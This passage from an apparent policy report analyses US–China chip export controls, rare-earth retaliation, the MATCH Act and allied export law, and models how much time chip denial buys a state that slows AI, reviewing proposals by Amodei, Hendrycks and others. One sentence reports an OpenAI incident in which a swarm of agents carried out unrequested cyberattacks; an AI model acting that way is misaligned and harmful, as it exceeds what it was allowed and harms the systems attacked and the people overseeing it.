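Beijing retaliated ten days later with licensing requirements for rare earth oxides, metals and magnet products (Camba 2026, *The Burn and the Choke*). These worked much like the American foreign direct product rule. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export goods if certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. China also planned to decide case by case on supplies for making chips at 14 nm or below, so the rules could have hurt TSMC, Samsung and ASML as well as American companies.

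Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, but on 30 October he and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended its October rules. China's April licensing rules stayed in force.

China had now used magnets to win relief from two American controls in about four months. Neither was among the most important. One covered the H20, a deliberately weakened chip, and the other, the Affiliates Rule, was only weeks old. The limits on Nvidia's best chips and on chipmaking machines stayed in place. The truce is good evidence that China can bargain for concessions, but little evidence of whether it could end the controls altogether.

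In November 2026 both governments extended the truce by only two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the Affiliates Rule suspended until 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that China extended its waivers for certain critical minerals to the same date, and Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that these include rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the two sides had proposed $60 billion worth of reciprocal tariff cuts but had not settled the details.

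A week after the extension, the United States announced its rule on remote access. China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The state-run Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) and Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026) both reported that the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted.

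Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and upbeat talks, but the dispute over AI chips continued. *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology. The truce had survived a new American control, so China does not respond to every tightening by cutting off magnets. But the truce expires about five weeks before the data centres' deadline, and China could ask for looser enforcement in return for another extension.

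### Whose leverage lasts longer

Camba argues that American control over chips will outlast Chinese control over rare earths. A rare earth ban does most of its damage at the start, and then high prices bring in new producers. In 2010, during a dispute between China and Japan, some rare earth prices rose about tenfold, and Japan paid for mines and plants elsewhere. Western companies developed the main refining methods decades ago and can use them again. New plants in Australia, Canada, Norway and the United States could considerably weaken China's position by the early 2030s.

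Stockpiles would help until then. The US government holds enough rare earths to supply some weapons makers for several months, and the carmakers Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's worth. A ban also hurts China's own magnet makers, because traders hoard material and drive up the domestic price. The Chinese price of one important oxide rose about 40 per cent in August 2025 after a disruption to shipments.

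Camba thinks chips are different because the technology keeps advancing. A country that learns to make this year's chip still cannot make next year's, and Chinese developers who buy the weaker chips that Washington permits stay dependent on American software.

This argument has two problems. Camba expects a rare-earth ban to create new suppliers but gives less weight to the same effect in chips, even though Chinese factories are already replacing foreign tools quickly outside lithography. Japan's record also partly supports China's side, because more than a decade after 2010 Japan still bought around 60 per cent of its rare earths from China. Camba concedes that heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures, will take longer to replace.

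Chinese retaliation can also take effect faster than a chip ban. A magnet shortage can stop a factory within weeks, while a chip ban leaves the buyer with all the chips it already has. Over ten years, Camba is probably right. But a state that wanted to slow its AI for one or two years would face Chinese retaliation at its strongest, before the new refineries opened and before the chip ban had done most of its damage. The state could prepare by stockpiling heavy rare earths, since industry uses them in small quantities, though China would have to keep selling while the stock grew.

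Most states that nuclear suppliers refused had nothing comparable to withhold. Pakistan did for a time, because the United States needed it to pass weapons to Afghan fighters after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and in 1981 the United States waived the sanctions it had imposed over Pakistan's enrichment programme.

### What allied law allows

The other governments that control parts of the chip supply chain have narrower export control laws than the United States. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* compared these laws in 2025.

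| Supplier | Main supplies | What its law allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Its own licence requirements, under an EU regulation | No list of restricted buyers; it would have to use sanctions |
| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for ASML | The same as the Netherlands | The same as the Netherlands |
| Japan | Etching, deposition and other tools | Licence requirements under a law of 1949 | Its list of restricted buyers covers only weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
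| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Its own controls on goods and on some buyers | Narrower powers over buyers than the United States has |
| Taiwan | Advanced chips | Its own controls on goods and buyers, some of them for China as a whole | Narrower powers over buyers than the United States has |

The Netherlands and Japan used these powers in 2023. The Netherlands relied on Article 9 of the EU regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, and Japan required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. None of the five has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and unlike the United States, they generally cannot bar their citizens from helping a foreign chip factory. China's laws are closer to the American model than the allies' laws are, because China has passed at least five laws since 2020 to expand its means of economic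 coercion.

The allies could also act through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but adding an item there can take three years, needs Russia's consent, and is not allowed to single out one country. CSIS concludes that besides legal powers, allies differ in their ability to enforce controls and their willingness to use them. Taiwan's conduct supports this conclusion. CSIS found that no ally had publicly restricted Chinese AI and chip companies by name, but in June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers without a new law.

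Fear of Chinese retaliation is one reason supplier countries are cautious. In 2022 China's ambassador to The Hague warned that his country would not "just swallow" Dutch cooperation with American controls. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned that they would have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

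### ASML and the MATCH Act

Sales to China made up 33 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expected about 20 per cent in 2026, according to a parliamentary question to the Dutch government. A complete ban on those sales would cost ASML about a fifth of its revenue every year. France, by contrast, lost a single order when it gave up selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant. France also received compensation when it withdrew from a similar sale to South Korea, and nobody has made ASML an offer on that scale.

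The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), which the US Congress has been considering since April 2026, relies mainly on threats. As introduced, it would stop sales of immersion DUV machines anywhere in China and restrict five Chinese chip companies by name (Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*). Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their machines, nearly all of which contain some American technology.

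The deadline varies between versions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which a sponsor offered in committee, would allow 240 days and one extension of up to 60 days, but Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) still gave 150 days in late November. Sponsors have now attached the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

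Supporters of the MATCH Act, such as FDD Action, want to close the gap between American and allied rules (*Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026). The biggest gap is in servicing. American toolmakers may not service machines in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that both companies keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate the machines and replace worn parts, and that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without these staff. A servicing ban would therefore weaken factories that China has already built, whereas a sales ban only limits new ones.

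ChinaTalk doubts the effect would be so large. Most of the engineers are Chinese and could keep working for the factories, and a Beijing company, RSLaser, might supply replacement lasers. But ChinaTalk thinks advanced chipmaking in China could stop for some years if ASML's machines did fail.

The Dutch government has tried both cooperation and protest. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, raised objections with Lutnick and members of Congress in June (van Gerven, 2026, in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). That month the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains, partly to show Congress that it was a reliable partner. In November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it".

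Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in reporting such quarrels, but its report drew on Politico, and Dutch journalists describe the dispute similarly. Darroch (2026) reports in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* that JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent because of the bill, and that Congress is due to vote in December.

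If the bill passes, ASML will probably obey, because it cannot build its machines without its American light source. The Dutch government could still refuse to enforce American rules, share less information about suspicious buyers, or decline the next request. The United States would gain control over current machines but might lose help it needs to detect evasion.

### What kept CoCom together

CoCom, the Cold War committee that withheld technology from the Soviet bloc, lasted 45 years because its members all feared the Soviet army and sold the Soviet Union relatively little. Both conditions are weaker in China's case. *Hard Then, Harder Now* points out that European and East Asian countries see China as a less direct threat than Washington does, and have more trade to lose.

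CoCom also worked best when its list of controlled goods was short, but the list kept growing. At first, members wanted to block only military technology exports. But the Soviet army depended on the civilian economy, and American officials decided in the 1970s that the ability to make a product mattered more than the product. They wanted to control computers and manufacturing skills that had many ordinary uses. Each addition put more of companies' sales at risk and gave customs officers more goods to check. US chip controls have grown in a similar way, from fast processors and advanced tools to memory, ordinary-looking components and rented computing time.

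American pressure on CoCom members sometimes worked. In 1987 US analysts learned that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Congress punished both companies, and Japan tightened its export law. Pressure had failed in 1982, when President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months.

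In 1987, the companies had broken a rule that their own governments had accepted, whereas in 1982 Washington was imposing a rule that its allies had rejected. The MATCH Act looks more like the 1982 case. ChinaTalk replies that the current dispute follows years of negotiation, and that Europe saw the pipeline as vital to its energy supply, while chipmaking tools matter mainly to a few companies. But the Dutch government treats ASML's business as a national interest, and five other governments sided with the Dutch.

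Nuclear suppliers had an easier time holding together. Even the Soviet Union wanted fewer states to have the bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most buyers had accepted, gave exporters a reason to refuse sales. No treaty gives the Dutch government such a reason to refuse sales to China. But the United States needs the cooperation of only about four other governments to control the most important steps in chipmaking, while nuclear suppliers had to police thousands of companies that made ordinary parts.

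### Lobbying and changes of policy in Washington

Allies have reason to wonder how long the United States will keep its controls. In 2025 Washington reversed itself within months on the H20 and the Affiliates Rule. It then allowed sales of the better H200, and a year later it tightened the rules on remote access. It is hard to persuade the Dutch government to give up sales of older chipmaking machines while Nvidia is allowed to sell China chips that SMIC can't match.

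Company lobbying probably explains some of these changes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump shortly before the H20 decision in July 2025. But Washington also wanted magnets that month, so it is impossible to say how much lobbying contributed to the decision. Nvidia also opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers before Chinese ones, and Congress left it out of the defence bill that December.

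Companies also disagree about export controls. Some, like Anthropic, want them tightened. American toolmakers could gain from the MATCH Act because it would stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from selling the servicing that American companies have had to give up.

A slowdown at home would probably strengthen the case for selling abroad. In 2026 Nvidia can sell nearly every advanced chip it makes to American customers and their partners, so Chinese sales are extra revenue. If the United States limited how much its own developers could build, Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers would have spare capacity, and China would be the largest customer left. No government has tried this, but chip controls meant to slow AI would have to withstand more commercial pressure than the present controls do.

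The MATCH Act would remove some of the president's freedom to loosen controls. ChinaTalk suggests this could help American negotiators, who could tell Beijing that the decision was out of their hands. Congress did something similar in 1974, when it tied trade with the Soviet Union to emigration rights against the wishes of an administration seeking better relations. But a president can enforce a law weakly, and the House substitute would expire after five years.

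Nuclear controls had firmer legal support than chip controls do. When President George W. Bush wanted to sell reactors to India, he needed Congress to pass an exemption from its 1978 law on safeguards and every other member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to consent. A president can allow the sale of better chips to China without an act of Congress or the consent of other supplier countries.

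## How much time denial could buy a state that slows down

No state has used a lead in AI to slow down, so any estimate of the time denial could add has to come from a model. With round numbers close to current rates, a leader with ten times its rival's computing power could stop for about a year before the rival caught up. If denial halved the growth of the rival's hardware, the leader could stop for about a year and a half. The measured lag of Chinese models suggests the real time is shorter.

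### The waiting time

Developers improve models by using more chips and by finding better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* combines the two as effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the factor by which better algorithms and data reduce the computing needed. If a developer has the same chips as last year but its methods need a third as much computing for the same result, its effective compute has tripled.

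Suppose that the leader stops and the follower's effective compute grows by a fixed factor every year. The follower catches up when its accumulated growth equals the leader's starting advantage. Taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

*years to catch up = ln(advantage) ÷ ln(growth)*

The time gained grows with the logarithm of the leader's compute advantage, so each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time. Going from 10 to 20 times the follower's compute gains the leader only as much time as going from equal compute to twice as much.

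If the leader slows down without stopping, the follower gains only by the difference between the two rates:

*years to catch up = ln(advantage) ÷ (ln(follower's growth) − ln(leader's growth))*

A follower that grows no faster than the leader never catches up.

The follower's growth is itself a product:

*growth = hardware growth × algorithmic progress*

Denial can cut hardware growth. It mostly can't cut algorithmic progress, because methods spread through papers and through researchers who change jobs.

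### An example with current rates

The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so the example assumes that a follower free to buy chips would triple its hardware every year. (That may be slightly high now. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.) For algorithms, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, and the example uses 3. The follower's effective compute then grows ninefold a year:

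*ln(10) ÷ ln(9) ≈ 1.0 year*

Now suppose that denial halves hardware growth, from 3-fold to 1.5-fold. This is close to what the present controls seem to achieve. China had 2.5 to 2.9 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, including rented chips, and its own factories and smugglers were on course to add about 1.7 million in 2026, which is growth of about 1.6-fold. Total growth falls to 4.5:

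*ln(10) ÷ ln(4.5) ≈ 1.5 years*

In the sum *L* + *D* − *R*, the existing lead, *L*, is one year, and the delay from denial, *D*, is six months. A leader that stopped for four months would end up further ahead than it began. One that stopped for a year would keep about six months of its lead, and one that stopped for two years would fall behind.

These results are illustrative and depend heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds about 2.1-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is about 10-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of AI, gives the highest figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The table shows how many months a follower would need to catch a leader that stops with a tenfold advantage.

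| Algorithmic progress per year | Hardware grows 3-fold | Hardware grows 1.5-fold | Hardware does not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| 3-fold | 13 | 18 | 25 |
| 10-fold | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 60-fold | 5 | 6 | 7 |

If algorithms improve slowly, halving the growth of the follower's hardware gains the leader ten months. If algorithms improve 60-fold a year, even freezing the follower's hardware completely gains the leader less than two months.

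MIRI's figure is in principle the relevant one, because the follower is trying to reach an existing level of ability, and the figure tracks how fast the computing power needed to do that falls. But the method fits lines through small numbers of models, and Epoch AI warns that such fits sometimes produce absurd rates, in one case 30,000-fold a year. A rate between 3-fold and 10-fold a year seems more likely. Halving the growth of the follower's hardware would then delay the follower by two to six months.

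Denial gains much more time for a leader that slows down than for one that stops. If a leader that normally grows ninefold a year slows to threefold, a follower growing ninefold would close a tenfold gap in 2.1 years. If denial held the follower to 4.5-fold, closing the gap would take 5.7 years. A leader that slowed only to 4.5-fold, about two-thirds of its old pace on a logarithmic scale, would keep its full lead for as long as the denial held.

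Chip denial could hold into the 2030s. *Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecasts that China will make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if it becomes robust and covers key equipment and components.

The example overstates what denial achieves, though. If the leader's effective compute were growing ninefold a year and China's only 4.5-fold, the American advantage would double every year and the lag of Chinese models would grow by almost four months a year. Measurements up to December 2026 show smaller changes in the lag, in both directions. Chinese developers are probably making up some of the missing hardware in other ways.

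### How large the advantage is

The tenfold advantage is also an assumption. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad brings the ratio closer to 6 to 1.

People also cite much larger ratios, most of which compare the chips that each country adds in a year. The best known come from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, a study by Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) for the Institute for Progress. They assumed that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, that three-quarters of the chips not sold to China would stay in the United States, and that China would make the equivalent of 167,000. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would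 add 31 times as much computing power as China. If smugglers diverted 4 per cent of American output, the share they estimated for 2024, the ratio would fall to between 11 and 12.

The other scenarios concerned the B30A, a chip with half the performance of a B300 at about half the price, which Nvidia wanted to sell to China. If Chinese companies bought 26 per cent of Nvidia's planned output, the American advantage in new chips would be 3.3 to 4 times. If they bought 45 per cent, it would be 1.7 to 2.4 times. In the most extreme case, if every American chip company sold freely, China would add slightly more than the United States. The lower figure in each range assumes that factories couldn't expand, so every chip sold to China meant one fewer for other buyers.

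President Trump refused to allow B30A sales and then permitted sales of the older H200. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* (2025) estimated a US advantage of 21 to 49 times with no exports or smuggling, and 1.2 to 6.7 times with unlimited H200 sales. The ranges are wide partly because it was unclear how much developers would use 4-bit calculation, which is faster but less exact, on Nvidia's newest chips.

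Comparing only new chips overstates the lead in total computing power, because the follower keeps its old chips. The next table takes the October scenarios in which factories could expand and adds their new chips to the stocks at the end of 2025, which were roughly 16 million H100 equivalents in the United States and 2.7 million available to China. It also shows how long a follower growing ninefold a year would take to catch up if the United States stopped.

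| What China gets in 2026 | US advantage in new chips | US advantage in all chips, end of 2026 | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own chips | 31 | about 11 | 13 |
| Its own and smuggled chips | 11.7 | about 8 | 11 |
| 45 per cent of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | about 3 | 6 |

Smuggling cuts the ratio of the leader's new chips to its rival's by almost two-thirds, but shortens the time the leader can wait by only about two months. Large legal sales shorten it far more, and the loss would grow each year. If they continued until the leader had only twice as many chips in total as its rival, it could wait about four months.

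Single decisions look smaller when measured by how long the leader could halt than when measured in chips. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, calculates in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* that selling China 900,000 H200s would give it about two years' worth of its own chip production. Epoch AI's later estimate of Chinese output would reduce that to about ten months' worth. The sale would shorten the leader's possible halt by a little over two months, given China's existing stock of 2.7 million and 4.5-fold growth. Cutting off all the computing power that Chinese companies rent would lengthen the halt by two to four months.

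### Published estimates of the lead

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, or half to one full generation of models (GPT-4 to GPT-5 is one generation). It gives no derivation. Under the formula, this estimate implies that the follower's effective compute grows about 3-fold to 10-fold a year, which matches the slower rates in the first table.

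Alexander was defending ordinary safety rules, such as testing and disclosure, not a halt. He estimates that these rules add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training, which would shrink a tenfold advantage to 9.8-fold. At ninefold annual growth, the leader would lose about three days. His argument is strong for rules of this kind but has little bearing on a slowdown lasting months.

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that the United States might be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it first stopped smuggling, closed off foreign data centres and curbed distillation. It cited an estimate that stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. A lead of 12 to 24 months then implies growth of 3-fold to 11-fold a year, almost the same range as Alexander's. The two estimates agree largely because they start from similar ratios, so Anthropic's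 adds little independent support. Anthropic was also arguing for tighter controls.

The lag between actual models gives a separate check. As scaling01 points out, lag can mean either how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, or how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current position. The published lags of four to eight months are of the first kind, but a state planning to stop needs to know the second. A follower with few chips will take longer to cover the distance than the leader did.

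If the leader's effective compute grows ninefold a year, it doubles in four months and roughly quadruples in eight. A follower growing 4.5-fold a year would need 6 to 12 months to make the same gains. This is well below the 18 months in the example, which assumed that American models benefit from 10 times as much effective compute as Chinese ones, because the lag implies only 2 to 4 times as much.

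The shorter figure deserves more weight, because a comparison of finished models reflects copying, better data and anything else that a chip count misses. It could still be too short, because the comparison excludes unreleased American models.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, could account for much of the difference. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes, from what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation could shrink a tenfold gap in computing power several-fold but probably not close it. Dividing a tenfold gap by three or four leaves an effective advantage of about threefold, in the middle of the range that the lags imply.

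### What the formula leaves out

A country's total stock of chips is a poor guide to the size of any one training run. In both countries, many chips serve customers or belong to companies that don't build frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, faster than the world's stock of chips. A follower could also expand its largest runs faster than its chip stock by concentrating its chips. If a government raised one developer's share of the country's chips from a tenth to a half, that developer would have five times the compute, the same increase as 13 months of growth at 4.5-fold a year. Other companies and their customers would have less compute, but a government that feared falling behind might accept this.

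Building one huge site from Chinese chips would still be difficult. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Algorithmic progress may also depend on hardware, which would make denial more effective than the example suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it found, on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more as training runs grow. The main example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. To get the same result as an older design, it needed about a sixth as much computing in small experiments and one twenty-sixth as much in experiments with thirty times more computing power. A follower short of chips would get less from such changes. If denial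 reduced its algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 2-fold a year as well as halving its hardware growth, the wait would rise from 18 months to 25.

This evidence is thin, however. The experiments reached only about a hundred-thousandth of the scale that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* draws conclusions about. Epoch AI also notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute. This suggests that better data matters a good deal, and a follower can improve its data with fewer chips.

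The formula assumes steady growth, but AI that does AI research could make growth uneven. Better models would find better algorithms, which would produce better models. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on how much progress each increase in research effort yields. Some published estimates imply that it would speed up and others that it would die out, and a shortage of chips for experiments might slow it in either case. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains from AI-assisted research to be noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected them to become so within a few years.

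While both sides race, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research favours the leader, who has better models and more chips to run them on. Once the leader stops, only the follower benefits. If AI systems doing research raised the follower's algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 9-fold a year, an 18-month wait would shrink to 11 months, even with the follower's hardware growth halved. A leader that planned its halt using this year's growth rates could therefore have less time than it expected.

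### Followers who copy the leader

This section has so far assumed that the follower improves at the same speed whatever the leader does. But a follower that relies on copying the leader would slow down when the leader did. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI by itself, points out that some people who warn that China would overtake a slower America also complain that Chinese models are copies of American ones. If the complaint is right, slowing American models might slow Chinese ones too, even without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and suggests measuring how much of each foreign model's ability depends on public American models, but nobody has yet produced a reliable figure.

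A developer that only copied, and needed seven months to reproduce each advance, would stay seven months behind however fast the leader moved, so the leader could slow down as much as it liked without being overtaken. A fully independent developer would catch up as the formula predicts.

Chinese companies fall somewhere between the two. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* finds a cycle in which a frontier company makes an advance, and the others then work out what it did and close the gap. Similarly, Epoch AI reports that several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, some with several times less training compute. It also observes that many of the best-known innovations, including reasoning models and scaling laws, came from companies with plenty of chips. But Chinese researchers have also invented new methods, and *America First* notes that several of these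 methods have become central to American models.

A halt by the leader would do more to stop a rival that copies it from overtaking than from catching up, because the rival could keep learning from the leader's existing models until it had closed most of the gap. Suppose the rival's algorithms improved 3-fold a year while it had a leader to learn from, and 1.5-fold a year after that. With hardware growing 1.5-fold a year throughout, its progress would slow to about half the earlier pace. A halt that lasted too long would therefore be more likely to end with the two sides roughly level than with the rival far ahead.

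The leader could slow copiers further by restricting its best models to its own use or to a few trusted customers. *America First* suggests that American companies might release new abilities more slowly while making nearly as much progress internally. That would protect the lead, but the development that worries supporters of a slowdown would continue out of sight. A leader that had really stopped could also withdraw access to its existing models, but Chinese developers would still have the answers they had already collected from them and any American models whose weights were public.

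## Proposals to slow down and deny at once, and the case against them

American executives and researchers have published several plans to slow American AI while denying China chips, but they disagree about the purpose of the ban. In some plans, it protects the American lead while the United States slows down. In others, it is a threat meant to make China slow down too, or a way to enforce an agreement that both countries have signed. The purpose determines whether China could do anything to end the ban.

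### Spending part of a lead on safety

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a simple version in February 2025. He told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps use six months of that lead to make its own AI safe. He wanted export controls to widen the lead, because trying to stay ahead by building faster leaves less time for care. The United States would slow by six months while denying China the best chips, and Amodei did not say what would end the denial.

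The two-year lead was only an example. The lags measured in 2026 ranged from three to eight months, so a six-month slowdown would use up most or all of the lead unless further denial delayed China by about as long.

Amodei had little hope for a treaty because, he said, American companies are all subject to the same law, but no authority stands above the United States and China. He guessed that agreements with China might make things 10 per cent safer. He thought they could do more only if there were very strong evidence that AI threatened every country, and he did not think anyone had such evidence yet.

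### Pacing at home and no chips for China

By September 2026 Amodei had decided that the industry had to slow down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and in an incident at OpenAI, a swarm of agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps. Frontier companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe. Anthropic committed only to letting in outside evaluators, who can check whether a company is slowing down but do not slow it themselves.

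Along with these steps, Amodei wanted Washington to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to Stan. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that this would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) restated the third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei also rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Under this plan, American companies slow down somewhat and China loses access to chips, tools and rented computing power, apparently even if it cooperates.

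Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has enough of a lead over China in AI computing power to adopt such a plan. The paper puts US computing power at about nine times China's, though Epoch AI's figures imply six or seven times. As AI improves, more chips let a country run more AI researchers and experiments, and also more AI workers in the economy and, if needed, the armed forces. The argument about workers holds up better under a slowdown, because a country that paces its research can still use its chips in the economy but limits how much they speed up research.

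### Chips as fissile material

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments treat advanced chips like fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Officials would track the chips' locations, license their transfer and stop smugglers. The main aim is to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states, so the denial has no natural end.

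Their plan relies on fear of sabotage to restrain the great powers, so none of them has to promise a slowdown. A state that saw a rival close to building an AI that could dominate everyone else might disable the project with a cyberattack or even bomb the data centre, so a sensible government would not try to build such an AI. This is in tension with Amodei's plan, because if an overwhelming lead provokes sabotage, a ban that widens the lead makes sabotage more likely.

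### Denial for a mutual slowdown

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle trade until China agrees to a slowdown that binds both countries. Under their plan, the denial would end, or never begin, if China agreed.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further and draft a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their treaty would therefore have the two countries lead a worldwide halt until developers could build superintelligence safely,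 which could take decades.

The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 used and roughly a five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. No one could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed they would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The American remote access rule of November 2026 starts to apply at 760 H100s, nearly 50 times the treaty's limit of 16.

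Under the treaty, everyone could keep using existing models. Inspectors would at first need regular physical access to the chips, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some inspections. Export controls on chips and chipmaking supplies would help keep other states from starting their own projects. Like the Baruch Plan, the treaty would apply its controls to the country proposing them. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks, and they concede that governments do not yet have the political will.

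### China's reply to Amodei

The commerce ministry's charge of technological hegemony was probably not a reply to Amodei's essay, although Stan presents it as one. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry used almost the same words about American accusations of distillation on 9 September, three days before the essay came out. It was the foreign ministry that responded to the essay. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

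State media were harsher. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) describes a Global Times editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Three Chinese researchers also criticised the essay in a Global Times report that People's Daily Online republished. Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, pointed out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic from Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a former colleague of Amodei, said that companies gain political influence and a higher valuation when people believe AI will decide the fate of nations.

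Xiang describes the plan accurately, though Chinese state media have their own reasons to discredit export controls and the researchers are guessing at Amodei's motives. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute in the United States, made a similar point to the Associated Press. If Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting China's access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

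Political scientists call this kind of problem a security dilemma. One state acts to make itself safer, its rival feels less safe and responds, and both can end up worse off. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A frightened government might speed up its own AI development, which would work against a slowdown.

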